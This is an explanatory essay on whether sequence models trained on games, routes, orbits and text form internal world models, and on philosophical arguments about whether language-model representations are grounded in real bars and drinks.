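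Nanda and his colleagues also found that a linear probe can read off which discs the last move flipped, so the hidden states carry information about the effect of an action as well as the resulting position. Changing the hidden states along the linear probe's directions again changed the predicted moves. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) describes a similar finding in chess. A model trained on written records of games makes legal moves 99.8% of the time, and a linear probe can read the board from its hidden states.

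### One rule or a thousand

The model seems to have learned the rule for flipping discs in pieces, although a person can state it in a sentence and apply it anywhere on the board. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report posted on the forum LessWrong in 2024, describes one of the pieces. If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the model shifts towards treating B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the player who has just moved. This shortcut is sometimes wrong because it ignores who owned those discs, but later layers usually correct the result.

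The model also seems to check for legal moves by detecting separate patterns of discs. The report counts 1,036 patterns that can make a move legal, 15 to 18 for each square. For three quarters of them, the researchers found a neuron (one of the units that make up a layer) in the middle layers that detected the pattern almost perfectly, either alone or along with other patterns that allow the same move. Other neurons responded mainly to how many moves the players had made, a useful shortcut because corners are rarely legal early in a game.

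Singh and colleagues automated the search and found that short logical rules gave a good account of 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer. They tested the rules by switching neurons off. Suppose either a diagonal or a row of discs can make H3 legal. Switching off the neurons for the diagonal should hurt the prediction of H3 when the diagonal makes it legal, but not when the row does. Across the 48 squares outside the centre, the probability of the move fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of cases where the line matching the switched-off neurons made the move legal, and in 8% of cases where a different line did. The effect is specific but incomplete, so the model must have other ways of finding legal moves. The other neurons in the layer may be doing something that short rules don't describe.

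None of this contradicts the evidence that the model represents the board, since the local rules are a proposed account of how it computes the board and uses it. The dispute is about whether a model that works this way has learned the rule of the game. In the comments on the report, one reader argued that an ordinary program for finding legal moves also performs a long series of local checks, and would also look like a mass of unrelated rules if it ran them all at once, as a transformer does. Another pointed out that the obvious method of updating the board after each move takes up to 60 steps, while the model has only eight layers.

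These are good reasons not to expect the model to work through a game as a person would. But the model occasionally makes an illegal move, which a short program would never do. A general rule would also cover patterns missing from the training games, which a thousand separately learned rules might not. A language model could similarly have one rule for "went to the bar", another for "drove to the airport" and hundreds more, and correctly keep track of where people are in most stories without anything like Schank's PTRANS. The researchers say they can't rule out that the Othello model has a single compact procedure alongside its local rules.

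### Two routes to the same corner

Checking that a model's next moves are legal is a weak test of whether it represents the state of its world. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, illustrate this with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns, each holding 1,000 discs, and continues until the board is full. A program that always gives every column a probability of 1/7 has no information about the board, yet more than 99% of its moves are legal because columns rarely fill up until the game is nearly over.

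They therefore looked at longer continuations. For any text s, let L(s) be the set of continuations in which the model gives every token a probability above some small threshold, here 0.01. If s₁ and s₂ lead to the same situation, then whatever can follow one can follow the other, so

L(s₁) = L(s₂)

If two sequences lead to different situations, some continuation should be possible after one sequence but not the other, though it may be many tokens long. This criterion is close to the definition of a causal state, except that it concerns which continuations are possible instead of how probable each one is.

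Vafa and colleagues applied the test to routes through Manhattan. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides and generated routes between them on a map with 4,580 intersections. Each training sequence gave the start, the destination and a list of directions such as "north" and "east". One model learned from shortest routes and another from random ones. The model trained on shortest routes navigated well, and 97% of the routes it produced for new pairs of places were the shortest possible.

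For the same-place test, the researchers chose two routes that reached the same intersection on the way to the same destination. For the detours, they had the model generate a route turn by turn but sometimes replaced its turn with a random legal one that still left a way to reach the destination.

| | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random routes |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable next turn is legal | almost 100% | almost 100% |
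| Linear probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 99% |
| Score on the same-place test | 10% | 50% |
| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid routes with detours at 1% of turns | 69% | 99% |
| Valid routes with detours at 10% of turns | 8% | 100% |
| Valid routes with detours at 50% of turns | 0% | 97% |
| Valid routes with detours at 75% of turns | 0% | 74% |

The first two rows would usually count as good evidence that a model has learned the map. But when the researchers tried to draw a map consistent with the routes from the model trained on random routes, they had to add streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. Occasional errors could not account for this, because when the researchers added errors at the same rate to correct routes, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

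The same-place test is strict, because a pair of routes fails if there is a single discrepancy in a long continuation. The detours are also a somewhat unfair test of the model trained on shortest routes, since its training data never included a taxi turning away from its destination and so gave no examples of what to do next. The model trained on random routes had many strange turns in its training data, and it handled most detours. Its score of 50% on the same-place test is therefore the more informative failure, because it shows that a model can find its way from almost anywhere even when irrelevant details of the journey affect which turns it allows.

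The two Othello models of Li and colleagues differed in a similar way. The one trained on random games did well on both versions of the test and played almost perfectly after unexpected moves. The one trained on championship games usually failed to recognise when two openings led to the same board, and it failed as soon as the researchers forced an unexpected move. Expert players avoid most legal moves, so their games contain less information about what the rules allow.

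### Planets without gravity

The same group, with some changes of author, next asked whether a model can apply what it has learned to a new task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems with an R² above 0.9999. Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits very accurately, from the fact that they are ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained them with a force that depends on the masses m₁ and m₂ of the two bodies and the distance r between them:

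F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

If the transformer had found something like Newton's law, it should have learned to predict forces from a few examples. The researchers trained it further on the true forces at 1% of the points in our solar system's orbits, and its predictions for the other points were poor. They also trained it on force strengths in thousands of systems, then used a program to search for a formula that fit its predictions. For one sample of systems, the best formula was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't include distance. Other samples gave different and equally odd formulas. The same exercise recovered Newton's law when applied to a simple program that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

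A planet's orbit reveals almost nothing about the planet's mass, which could have made the exercise impossible, so the researchers included two true force values from every test sequence in the training data. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses and got F ∝ m₁ / eʳ. This formula is still wrong, but it correctly makes the force weaker at greater distances.

In a more general version of the test, the researchers gave each situation a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the model on 100 examples. They checked whether it gave the same answer to new sequences that led to the same situation and tended to give different answers otherwise. In one simple world, a walker moves left, moves right or stays still on a line of up to five positions, and can't step off either end. Transformers predicted legal steps 100% of the time, but on the five-position line they scored 0.48 for treating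 sequences that ended at the same position alike, where 1 is perfect. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, scored 0.78.

In Othello, the transformer trained on games did no better on this test than one with random starting weights. When the researchers trained another type of network to draw the board, it often put discs in the wrong places, but the incorrect board frequently had the same legal moves as the true one. Vafa and colleagues conclude that such models often recover "enough of" the board to find the legal moves.

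This result is compatible with the linear probes that read more than 99% of squares correctly. The probes test whether the information is in the hidden states, while the new test examines which information a model relies on when it has only a few examples of a new task. A model could represent the whole board and still learn a new task using something simpler, such as which moves are legal. Two boards with the same legal moves now may also have different ones later, so a model that discarded the difference altogether would eventually make mistakes. Failure on the test is therefore only weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the board, but good evidence that it doesn't use the board as flexibly as a person would use a concept.

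### Ellipses or forces

Whether a transformer finds Newton's law also depends on how people set it up. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure on orbits to three features of the original design.

Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own token. Before training, the tokens for neighbouring intervals were no more alike than any others, so the model had to learn which positions were near each other. It learned this only roughly, and in its internal map a circular orbit became four fuzzy clouds of points. Liu and colleagues instead fed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers, so nearby positions had similar inputs from the start. With this change, small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the positions during training taught the model to recover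 from errors.

With both repairs, the transformer predicted orbits well, but when given 100 past positions, it still represented forces less well than the properties of an ellipse. A linear probe had an R² of about 0.9 for forces and 0.998 for the ellipse. When the researchers let the transformer use only the last two positions, the results reversed, with about 0.999 for forces and 0.9 for the ellipse.

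The reason is in the equation of motion. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t) Δt²

The first two terms give the position the planet would reach if it kept moving in a straight line at its current speed. The acceleration a, which is proportional to the force, bends that path towards the sun. A model that can use 100 positions can predict the next one by fitting a curve to them and continuing it, but a model that can use only two has almost no way to predict it without working out the acceleration.

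The curve-fitting model also predicted better over long stretches, because small errors in single positions matter less when there are a hundred positions. This fits poorly with Sutskever's view that more accurate prediction requires a deeper grasp of the underlying reality. The more accurate model had learned something true, since an ellipse is a real feature of an orbit. But for any object that doesn't follow an ellipse, what it learned was less useful than what the other model learned.

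Liu and colleagues used a simpler world, with one planet and a sun of fixed mass. The force there depends only on the planet's position, so it is much easier to represent. Their evidence comes from linear probes, so it doesn't establish that the model could use forces in a new task. But they show that the failure reported in 2025 was not inevitable for transformers, and that prediction alone doesn't determine which of two good accounts of the world a model will learn.

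A language model processing the bar sentence can also look back over thousands of tokens, so an updated record of where the man is becomes less necessary. Recurrent networks did better on the line of five positions, which fits this explanation, but nobody has shown that the explanation holds for stories.

### Detours in a story

"He went to the bar to have a drink" is like one of the shortest routes because it has a familiar beginning and the usual ending. A model could complete it with rules that work only for sentences like it. Researchers can check whether a model does this by adapting the tests from the artificial worlds.

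The same-place test needs two openings that leave the man in the same situation:

- He was in his room. He went down to the bar.
- He was in the bar. He went up to his room for his glasses, then came back down.

Not every continuation can be equally likely after both stories, because the second may go on to mention the glasses. But sentences that depend only on his location should be about equally likely after both. If the maid then knocks on the door of his room, "Nobody answered" should be equally likely in both stories. If the second story instead ends with him falling asleep upstairs, "Nobody answered" should become less likely in that story.

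To create a detour, the researcher could let a base model continue the story and occasionally replace one of its sentences with something unlikely but possible, such as "The barman explained that they now served only soup." The researcher would then measure how often the model later contradicts the new fact, for instance by giving the man a beer, and how quickly the contradictions increase as detours become more frequent. A model that has learned only how an evening in a bar usually goes should return to that pattern, while one that keeps track of the situation should continue the story consistently with the new fact.

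The transfer test could use a meaningless label. The researcher would train the model on a hundred short stories, each marked "blue" if someone ends up in a bar and "red" otherwise, then test it on new stories about speakeasies, hotel lounges and people who change their minds at the door. Success would show that the model groups these situations readily. Failure would be harder to interpret, as it was with Othello, because the model might have learned some other difference between the blue and red stories.

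### From small worlds to ordinary text

The Othello results prove that next-token prediction can produce a representation of a situation that no token describes, and that the model's predictions can depend on that representation. They don't prove that training on ordinary text has the same effect. A list of moves determines the whole board, but a story leaves out most facts about the situation it describes, and no one can write down the rules for how one sentence leads to another. Vafa and colleagues give this as the main limitation of their method, which needs a world with a known and finite set of states.

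The researchers also applied the same test to models trained on text, using puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that gave enough information. But when two sets of clues left the same seating arrangements possible, it often allowed different further statements after each set, and it scored 21% on the test. The best of the eight models scored 53%. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and most had training beyond next-word prediction, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems. The pattern still matches the Manhattan results, with excellent performance on the usual task but inconsistent treatment of equivalent situations.

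Size also affects the comparison. The Othello model has 25 million weights for one board game, and the researchers who found the local rules suspect that this gave it room to store a great many of them. A language model has far more weights, but it has to use them for bars, courts, chemistry and everything else people write about, so separate rules for every place and every verb would take up a larger share of its capacity. This is a reason to expect language models to share rules across situations more than the Othello model does, though how much more is unknown.

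The training data may matter most. Models trained on random games and routes recovered far more of the structure of their worlds than models trained on sensible ones. Most writing about bars resembles the sensible games and routes, because people go in, order and drink. But novels, jokes and court reports also describe bars that are shut and drinks that are poisoned. In these cases the usual sequence leads to wrong predictions, so a model can lower its loss by keeping track of what has happened.

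## Whether text-trained representations are about real bars and drinks

Suppose that a language model keeps track of a story in this way, and that researchers find a hidden state in it that behaves like a concept of a bar. The state appears after "pub" and "speakeasy" as well as "bar", it supports the right inferences, and changing it changes the model's predictions as expected. A sceptic can still say that the state is about the word "bar" and the words that go with it, not the places where people drink, because the model was trained on a great deal of text about bars but has had no contact with one.

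In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad illustrated a similar problem by imagining someone trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each entry leads only to more characters, so the learner never gets to the things they stand for. A program that uses Schank's INGEST is in the same position, since the programmer knows that INGEST stands for swallowing but the program has only a label and some rules. The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, who discuss Harnad's example in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, see no obvious improvement in replacing the symbols with lists of numbers. They ask what could give those numbers a meaning that doesn't depend on people interpreting them.

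### An octopus on the telegraph line

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn what it means, because nothing in its training connects words to things in the world. They imagined two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders. If she writes that she misses going to the bar, it might reply that it could do with a cold beer. But the octopus has never come across a bar or a beer, so it has nothing to connect the signals to.

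They predicted that the octopus would fail if the islander asked how to build a coconut catapult, because the answer depends on objects the octopus has never encountered. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often give plausible answers to such questions, so they retell the story with islanders who may never notice the switch. Without that prediction, the original argument rests on the intuition that the octopus's messages would be meaningless however sensible they seemed.

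Williams (2025) argues in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that this intuition is strongest for people who assume that a state can be about something only through a causal or informational link to it. A text-trained model might have such a link indirectly, if its states correlate with the word "bar" and the word correlates with bars. But people often write about things that are absent, past or imaginary, such as bars invented for novels, and Williams sees this as a serious difficulty for the indirect link.

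### The statistical explanation

Titus (2024), in *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?*, proposes that a system understands meanings only if the meanings of its states help causally explain what it does. She accepts that language models carry information about meanings but thinks their success has a simpler explanation. People use words meaningfully, so the patterns in their text correlate with what the words mean, and a system that responds only to the patterns will produce sensible text.

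One of Titus's examples is an experiment about a woman called Linda, who is outspoken and concerned about social justice. People tend to judge that Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In 2017 Sudeep Bhatia showed that in three sets of word embeddings, the list of numbers for Linda's description was closer to the one for "feminist bank teller" than to the one for "bank teller". He suggested that people might make such judgements in a similar way. Titus replies that descriptions like Linda's tend to occur near the word "feminist", and that this is enough to explain the result without supposing that the embeddings represent what a feminist is.

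This is convincing for word embeddings but less so for a language model. Titus counts the probability of the next word among the statistical properties to which a model may respond. Every good predictor responds to that probability, including one that estimates it by working out where a man is. The Othello model, for example, computed the state of the board in order to predict moves. So the claim that a model only tracks statistics describes what the model achieves, but not how it does so.

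Titus allows that a predictor might come to depend on meanings. As evidence, she asks for interventions on a model's internal states whose results are better explained by meanings than by word patterns. She knew of no such analysis of GPT-3 or its successors. Researchers have since done many interventions, such as the one that swapped "spider" for "ant", but they have seldom tested the two explanations against each other.

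The computer scientist Murray Shanahan argues that someone who asks a language model who first walked on the Moon is really asking which words are likely to follow that question in human text. Similarly, a base model that completes the bar sentence is predicting the next words, not answering the question of what the man went to do. This describes the task fairly but doesn't settle how a model performs it. Someone predicting what critics will write about a film, for example, could study the critics' habits or judge the film, and might well do both.

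### Meaning and intention

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reach their conclusion from two premises:

1. Words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions and other attitudes.
2. Language models can't have attitudes of the right kind.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with ambiguous words. Sita sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would judge that Sita has said something false. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though her listeners had good reason to think it meant the sports equipment. They extend the point to all words, because any string of sounds or letters could belong to many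 possible languages, and the speaker's attitudes determine which conventions apply.

The example shows that a speaker's intention can outweigh the context, but since Sita has an intention, it doesn't show that words produced without one have no meaning. Someone could accept everything about her case and still think that the conventions of English and the surrounding text can fix a meaning when no intention does.

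The second premise is easier to test, because Hattiangadi and Schoubye do not require conscious intentions. On their account, Sita's implicit beliefs about what "bat" means consist in her having one concept for the mammal and another for the equipment, and her intention in one of these concepts leading her to speak. We can therefore test whether a language model has separate internal states for a word's different meanings, and whether those states affect its output. They say it can't have separate states, because it encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whatever the word refers to.

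That is true only of the list the model starts with. Later layers take in the surrounding text, which is how Gemma's hidden state for "May" moved towards its place among the months. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also say that a model asked for directions from Jackson Heights, a neighbourhood in New York, has no memories of the place to consult. But the "Texas" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku look rather like the internal units that, on their account of implicit belief, correspond to things in the world. It is less clear whether such features amount to an intention to communicate.

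Their argument about an imaginary language is harder to answer. Suppose a community writes exactly the same sentences as English speakers but means something completely different by them. A model trained on its text would have the same weights and output as one trained on English, so the weights could not determine which language the model's words belong to.

Such a community is hard to describe in detail. If "bar" meant a chapel and "drink" meant a prayer, then "hangover", "barmaid" and "closing time" would also need new meanings, and so would every word connected with those. The whole system would have to fit a different set of facts as well as English fits ours. This makes the example far-fetched, but still possible in principle.

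Another reply is that a model's history can determine what its representations are about, even if its weights can't. Two identical photographs of identical twins show different people, because a different twin stood in front of the camera each time. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen use a similar idea to argue that language models can refer to things. In a version of their example, Lucy reads on an unreliable website that the mathematician Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats this, she says something false about Peano, although she knows nothing else about him. She gets the name's reference from the people who already use it, and Mandelkern and Linzen think a model can do the same. Hattiangadi and Schoubye, drawing on the philosopher Saul Kripke, reply that borrowing a reference requires an intention to use the name as others do. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon"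 and gives it to a pet aardvark isn't referring to the emperor. The disagreement therefore depends again on what counts as having an intention.

If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, a model's sentence about a bar is like a sentence-shaped trail that an ant has accidentally made in the sand. Readers give the sentence a meaning by treating it as if a competent speaker had written it, and they can even learn from it. But this conclusion concerns the model's output. A base model that gives "drink" a probability of 0.8 isn't asserting anything, and its hidden states might be about bars whether or not its output is a meaningful statement.

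### Postage stamps and bars

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the assumption that a word gets its meaning from the things it refers to. They use the example of postage stamps. A country could make its stamps from clear glass or make them too small to see, a stamp for a very large package might be bigger than a house, and intelligent ants might use a chemical scent. People recognise all of these as possible stamps even if they have never considered them before, so a link to the stamps they have seen can't determine the concept. Piantadosi and Hill suggest that a stamp is roughly something people pay for and attach to a letter so that someone will deliver it. The concept depends on its relations to payment, letters and delivery. For example, when credit cards changed what could count as payment, they also changed how people could buy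 stamps.

A bar is also defined by its relations to drinks, customers, staff and closing time, so it could be made of ice, or float in orbit and serve drinks in sealed pouches. Philosophers call a concept's relations to other concepts its conceptual role. If this role gives a concept its meaning, a hidden state that connects "bar" with those other concepts in the right ways has at least part of the meaning of "bar", and the octopus understands part of what it sends. Piantadosi and Hill accept that reference matters for some concepts, but treat it as an optional part of a concept's role.

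They also conclude that nobody can tell what a model means from its training objective or architecture, because these don't reveal how its internal states relate to one another. They compare text to measurements of the Moon's movement, which can support a theory of gravity because gravity produced the movement. Similarly, human concepts produced the text, so a learner may recover some of their structure from it. On this view, the probing and intervention experiments are relevant to meaning, whereas the octopus argument implies that they aren't.

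The main objection is that the same set of relations can fit more than one subject. Hattiangadi and Schoubye illustrate this with the word "and". A statement of the form "A and B" is true only when both parts are true, and a circuit has the same pattern if its lamp lights only when two switches are on. The pattern alone doesn't determine whether it concerns statements or switches. A richer network of relations rules out more alternatives, but not the imaginary community's language, which would share every relation found in English text.

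A few links to the world might be enough to remove the ambiguity. If someone brought the octopus ashore and taught it to recognise people, glasses and money, it could look for a place where people hand over money for filled glasses. The experiment with compass directions on a grid worked like this. But the octopus would have gained something it lacked in the water. Piantadosi and Hill can agree with Bender and Koller about what the octopus can do at every stage, and still say that it had most of the concept before it came ashore, while Bender and Koller say it had none.

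### Causal history, images and feedback

Coelho Mollo and Millière think a system needs a link to the world but may not need to see or move. They distinguish five things that researchers call grounding. A system might connect its state for "bar" to a real bar, to an image or a movement, to its states for other words, to what another speaker means, or to a database of facts. They argue that only the connection to a real bar, which they call referential grounding, solves the problem. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but does not agree that they have solved the problem.

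In a model trained on images, linking the word "bar" to an internal state for pictures of bars connects one representation to another, but doesn't explain what makes the picture state about bars. Titus makes a similar point about image generators. A system trained on captioned photographs learns the features of pictures captioned "dollar bill", which differ from the features of dollar bills. For example, a dollar bill has square corners, but they aren't square in a photograph taken at an angle.

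Images still add details that people might not bother to mention, such as the height of a bar's stools and the colour of its bottles. This may be why GPT-4's ratings improved most on the scales related to vision. So images can make a model's representation of a bar more detailed, even if they don't by themselves make it a representation of a bar.

In the 2026 version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for referential grounding. A state must have the right causal and informational relations to something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. They argue that language models can meet both conditions without images or a body. Bars affect what people write, and what people write affects the model's weights, so there is at least a causal chain. It is harder to establish whether training gives a state the function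 of carrying information about bars or only about words.

Williams explains how a history of selection can settle what a representation is about. A frog snaps its tongue at small black things that fly past. The habit survived because those things were usually flies, which are food, so the frog succeeds when it catches a fly and fails when it catches something else. For a language model, the corresponding history is its training. Next-word training rewards a model for matching the text, whether or not the text is true. Suppose that Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone had heard. A model that still completed "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw" would be predicting correctly, though it would be wrong if its task were to give the right answer.

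Human feedback seems to change the task. Reviewers compare a model's answers and often prefer one because it is true or helpful. Their preferences train a second network, which scores the model's answers during further training. If reviewers reject "The bar serves wine" because the bar has stopped serving alcohol, that fact about the bar helps explain why the model's answers change. Coelho Mollo and Millière's 2023 version therefore emphasized models trained with feedback, and Williams agrees that such models can acquire the task of giving true answers.

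Titus doubts that feedback changes models so deeply. InstructGPT, an early model trained with feedback, gave about twice as many truthful answers as GPT-3 on one test, but nearly all of the improvement came from replies such as "I have no comment" where it would otherwise have been wrong. OpenAI also acknowledged that ChatGPT's training with feedback had no source of truth. This evidence comes from 2022 systems, and occasional mistakes don't prevent a state from having a function, since frogs also snap at things that aren't flies. But it shows that rewarding truthful answers needn't give a model new knowledge of the world and may only teach it when to decline to answer.

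*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks whether models could be just as successful without referential grounding. If grounding depends on a model's history, they could. If a computer fault produced the same weights as a trained model, the accidental copy would predict every word equally well, although no bar had any part in its history. The copy would also be the same size, so neither logic nor limited storage requires a predictor's states to be about real bars in this historical sense. A trained model's states may still be about real bars because of where its training text came from.

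### When a shared structure counts

Williams looks for the link in how states relate to one another instead of in single states. A map represents a town partly because the distances on the map match the distances between the streets. In a rat's brain, certain cells become active in particular places, and the connections between them reflect which places are adjacent. The hidden states for place names in Llama-2 have a similar structure.

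A match of this kind proves little by itself, because matches are easy to find. The distances between states in a frog's brain might match the distances between asteroids in a distant galaxy. Williams therefore sets two conditions for representation. The system's processing must be causally sensitive to the internal structure, and the system's success at its task must depend on how well that structure matches what it supposedly represents. The match with the asteroids fails the second condition, because it doesn't affect whether the frog catches flies.

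There is some evidence that language models meet the first. Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick found that a model answering questions about capitals added a list of numbers to its hidden state, which changed its answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When they added the same list in other prompts, "China" could become "Beijing" and "Somalia" could become "Mogadishu". Adding the list had no effect in 37% of cases. The model's answers therefore depended, at least sometimes, on a consistent relation between its states for countries and those for capitals.

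The second condition is more difficult because the structures of the world and of text are so alike. A model could succeed because its states match the real relation between countries and capitals, or because they match the way people use the names. To separate these explanations, Williams proposes changing the hidden states so that they match one structure more closely and the other less. This requires cases where the two differ. For example, "Australia" may occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", its capital. If moving the states towards the real relation improves the model's performance more than moving them towards the pattern of use, the real relation is the better explanation of its success.

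In 2023 Yida Chen and others ran part of this test. They moved two models' hidden states for city names away from the cities' true coordinates, and the models became much worse at naming the country each city was in. But they didn't compare this with a change to the structure of word use. They also scored the answers by whether they were true, although both models had been trained only to predict text. Williams argues that such models should be scored by whether the change improves or worsens their predictions of text.

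A similar experiment with bars would need something that writers consistently misreport. Suppose that characters in fiction usually order whisky, while most customers in real bars order beer. Researchers could move a model's states for drinks towards real sales or towards fictional orders and measure the loss on many kinds of text. On fiction alone, the loss would be lower with the fictional pattern. But a model that also had to predict brewery reports, diaries and the remarks of people who know nothing about bars might do best by representing the real pattern once and adjusting it for each kind of writer. Williams describes a possible model like this, which starts from the true capitals and changes its answer when the text comes from someone bad at geography. For such a model, accurate prediction would depend on a match with the world, even without any feedback.

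### Using a map and making one

Some philosophers prefer to ask how much a model understands, as Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz do in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026). They distinguish conceptual understanding, which connects the different ways one thing appears, from understanding the state of the world and understanding principles. For the bar sentence, these would mean recognising a bar under many descriptions, tracking that the man is now in one, and having a general rule that people who go somewhere are then there.

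*Map Users and Mapmakers* (Wu, 2026) examines what evidence of this kind justifies. One of Beckmann and Queloz's examples of conceptual understanding is a feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images, and that changes a model's output when researchers amplify it. Another is a small network that learned to add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by 113. It saw 30% of the possible pairs in training and found a general procedure that worked for the rest. Beckmann and Queloz call this crystallised understanding of a principle. Fluid understanding would be the ability to find a new principle from a few examples.

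Wu illustrates the difference with two systems that have the same map of six places and the same method of finding routes, so they answer every question about the map identically. Both then receive reports about which places are connected in a different environment. One draws a new map, while the other keeps using the old one. Questions about the first map could not have revealed this difference. Wu sets out five kinds of evidence, which would apply to bars roughly as follows.

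| What researchers have shown | What this justifies saying | What still needs evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A state responds to bars under many descriptions and affects the output | The model recognises bars under such descriptions | It can learn to recognise a new kind of place |
| The model has a working rule for what counts as a bar | It can apply the rule to bars that it has never read about | It can discover such a rule |
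| It can use the word "zawk" after reading a definition | It can learn from definitions | It can learn from examples |
| It can use "zawk" after reading some examples | It can learn from examples | It can choose which examples to ask for |
| It still uses "zawk" correctly in a later conversation | It can keep what it has learned for that long | It can keep more, and for longer |

Wu assumes that the states have meaningful content, so we can't use the table to determine whether they are about real bars. The table does show that answering that question would settle little else. For example, two people could agree that the Othello model represents a board and still not know whether it could learn another game from examples.

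### Facts about models and choices of words

The positions differ mainly in what they require before a state or a sentence can be about bars.

| Position | What it requires | Could training on text alone provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bender and Koller | A connection between words and what speakers use them to convey | No |
| Titus | Behaviour that the meanings of internal states help to explain | Perhaps, but good predictions aren't enough evidence |
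| Hattiangadi and Schoubye, on outputs | Implicit intentions and beliefs about meaning | No |
| Piantadosi and Hill | The right relations to other concepts | Yes, in part |
| *The Vector Grounding Problem* | Causal relations to the world and a function that comes from selection | Yes, according to the 2026 version |
| Williams | A structure shared with the world that helps to explain success | Yes in principle, but the evidence is incomplete |

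Some of the disagreements would end if everyone knew a model's weights, its hidden states for every text and its complete training history. Whether a model has separate states for the different meanings of "bat" is a question of fact, and the evidence already goes against Hattiangadi and Schoubye on this point. Titus and Williams disagree about how much to expect from prediction, but they want similar evidence, and an experiment that separated real facts from patterns of word use could bring their views closer. Researchers can also measure how far feedback changes a model's internal states, as opposed to which outputs it produces.

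Other disputes would continue. Piantadosi and Hill could point to all the right relations between "bar", "drink" and "closing time", and Bender and Koller could still reply that relations between words aren't enough. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could examine every step by which a model produced the word "bar" and still disagree with Mandelkern and Linzen about whether borrowing a word requires an intention. The accidental copy of a trained model has the same conceptual roles as the original but none of its history, so Piantadosi and Hill would have to say that its states mean just as much, while Coelho Mollo and Millière would have to say that they aren't yet about anything. No experiment on the two models could settle this, because every measurement would come out the same for both.
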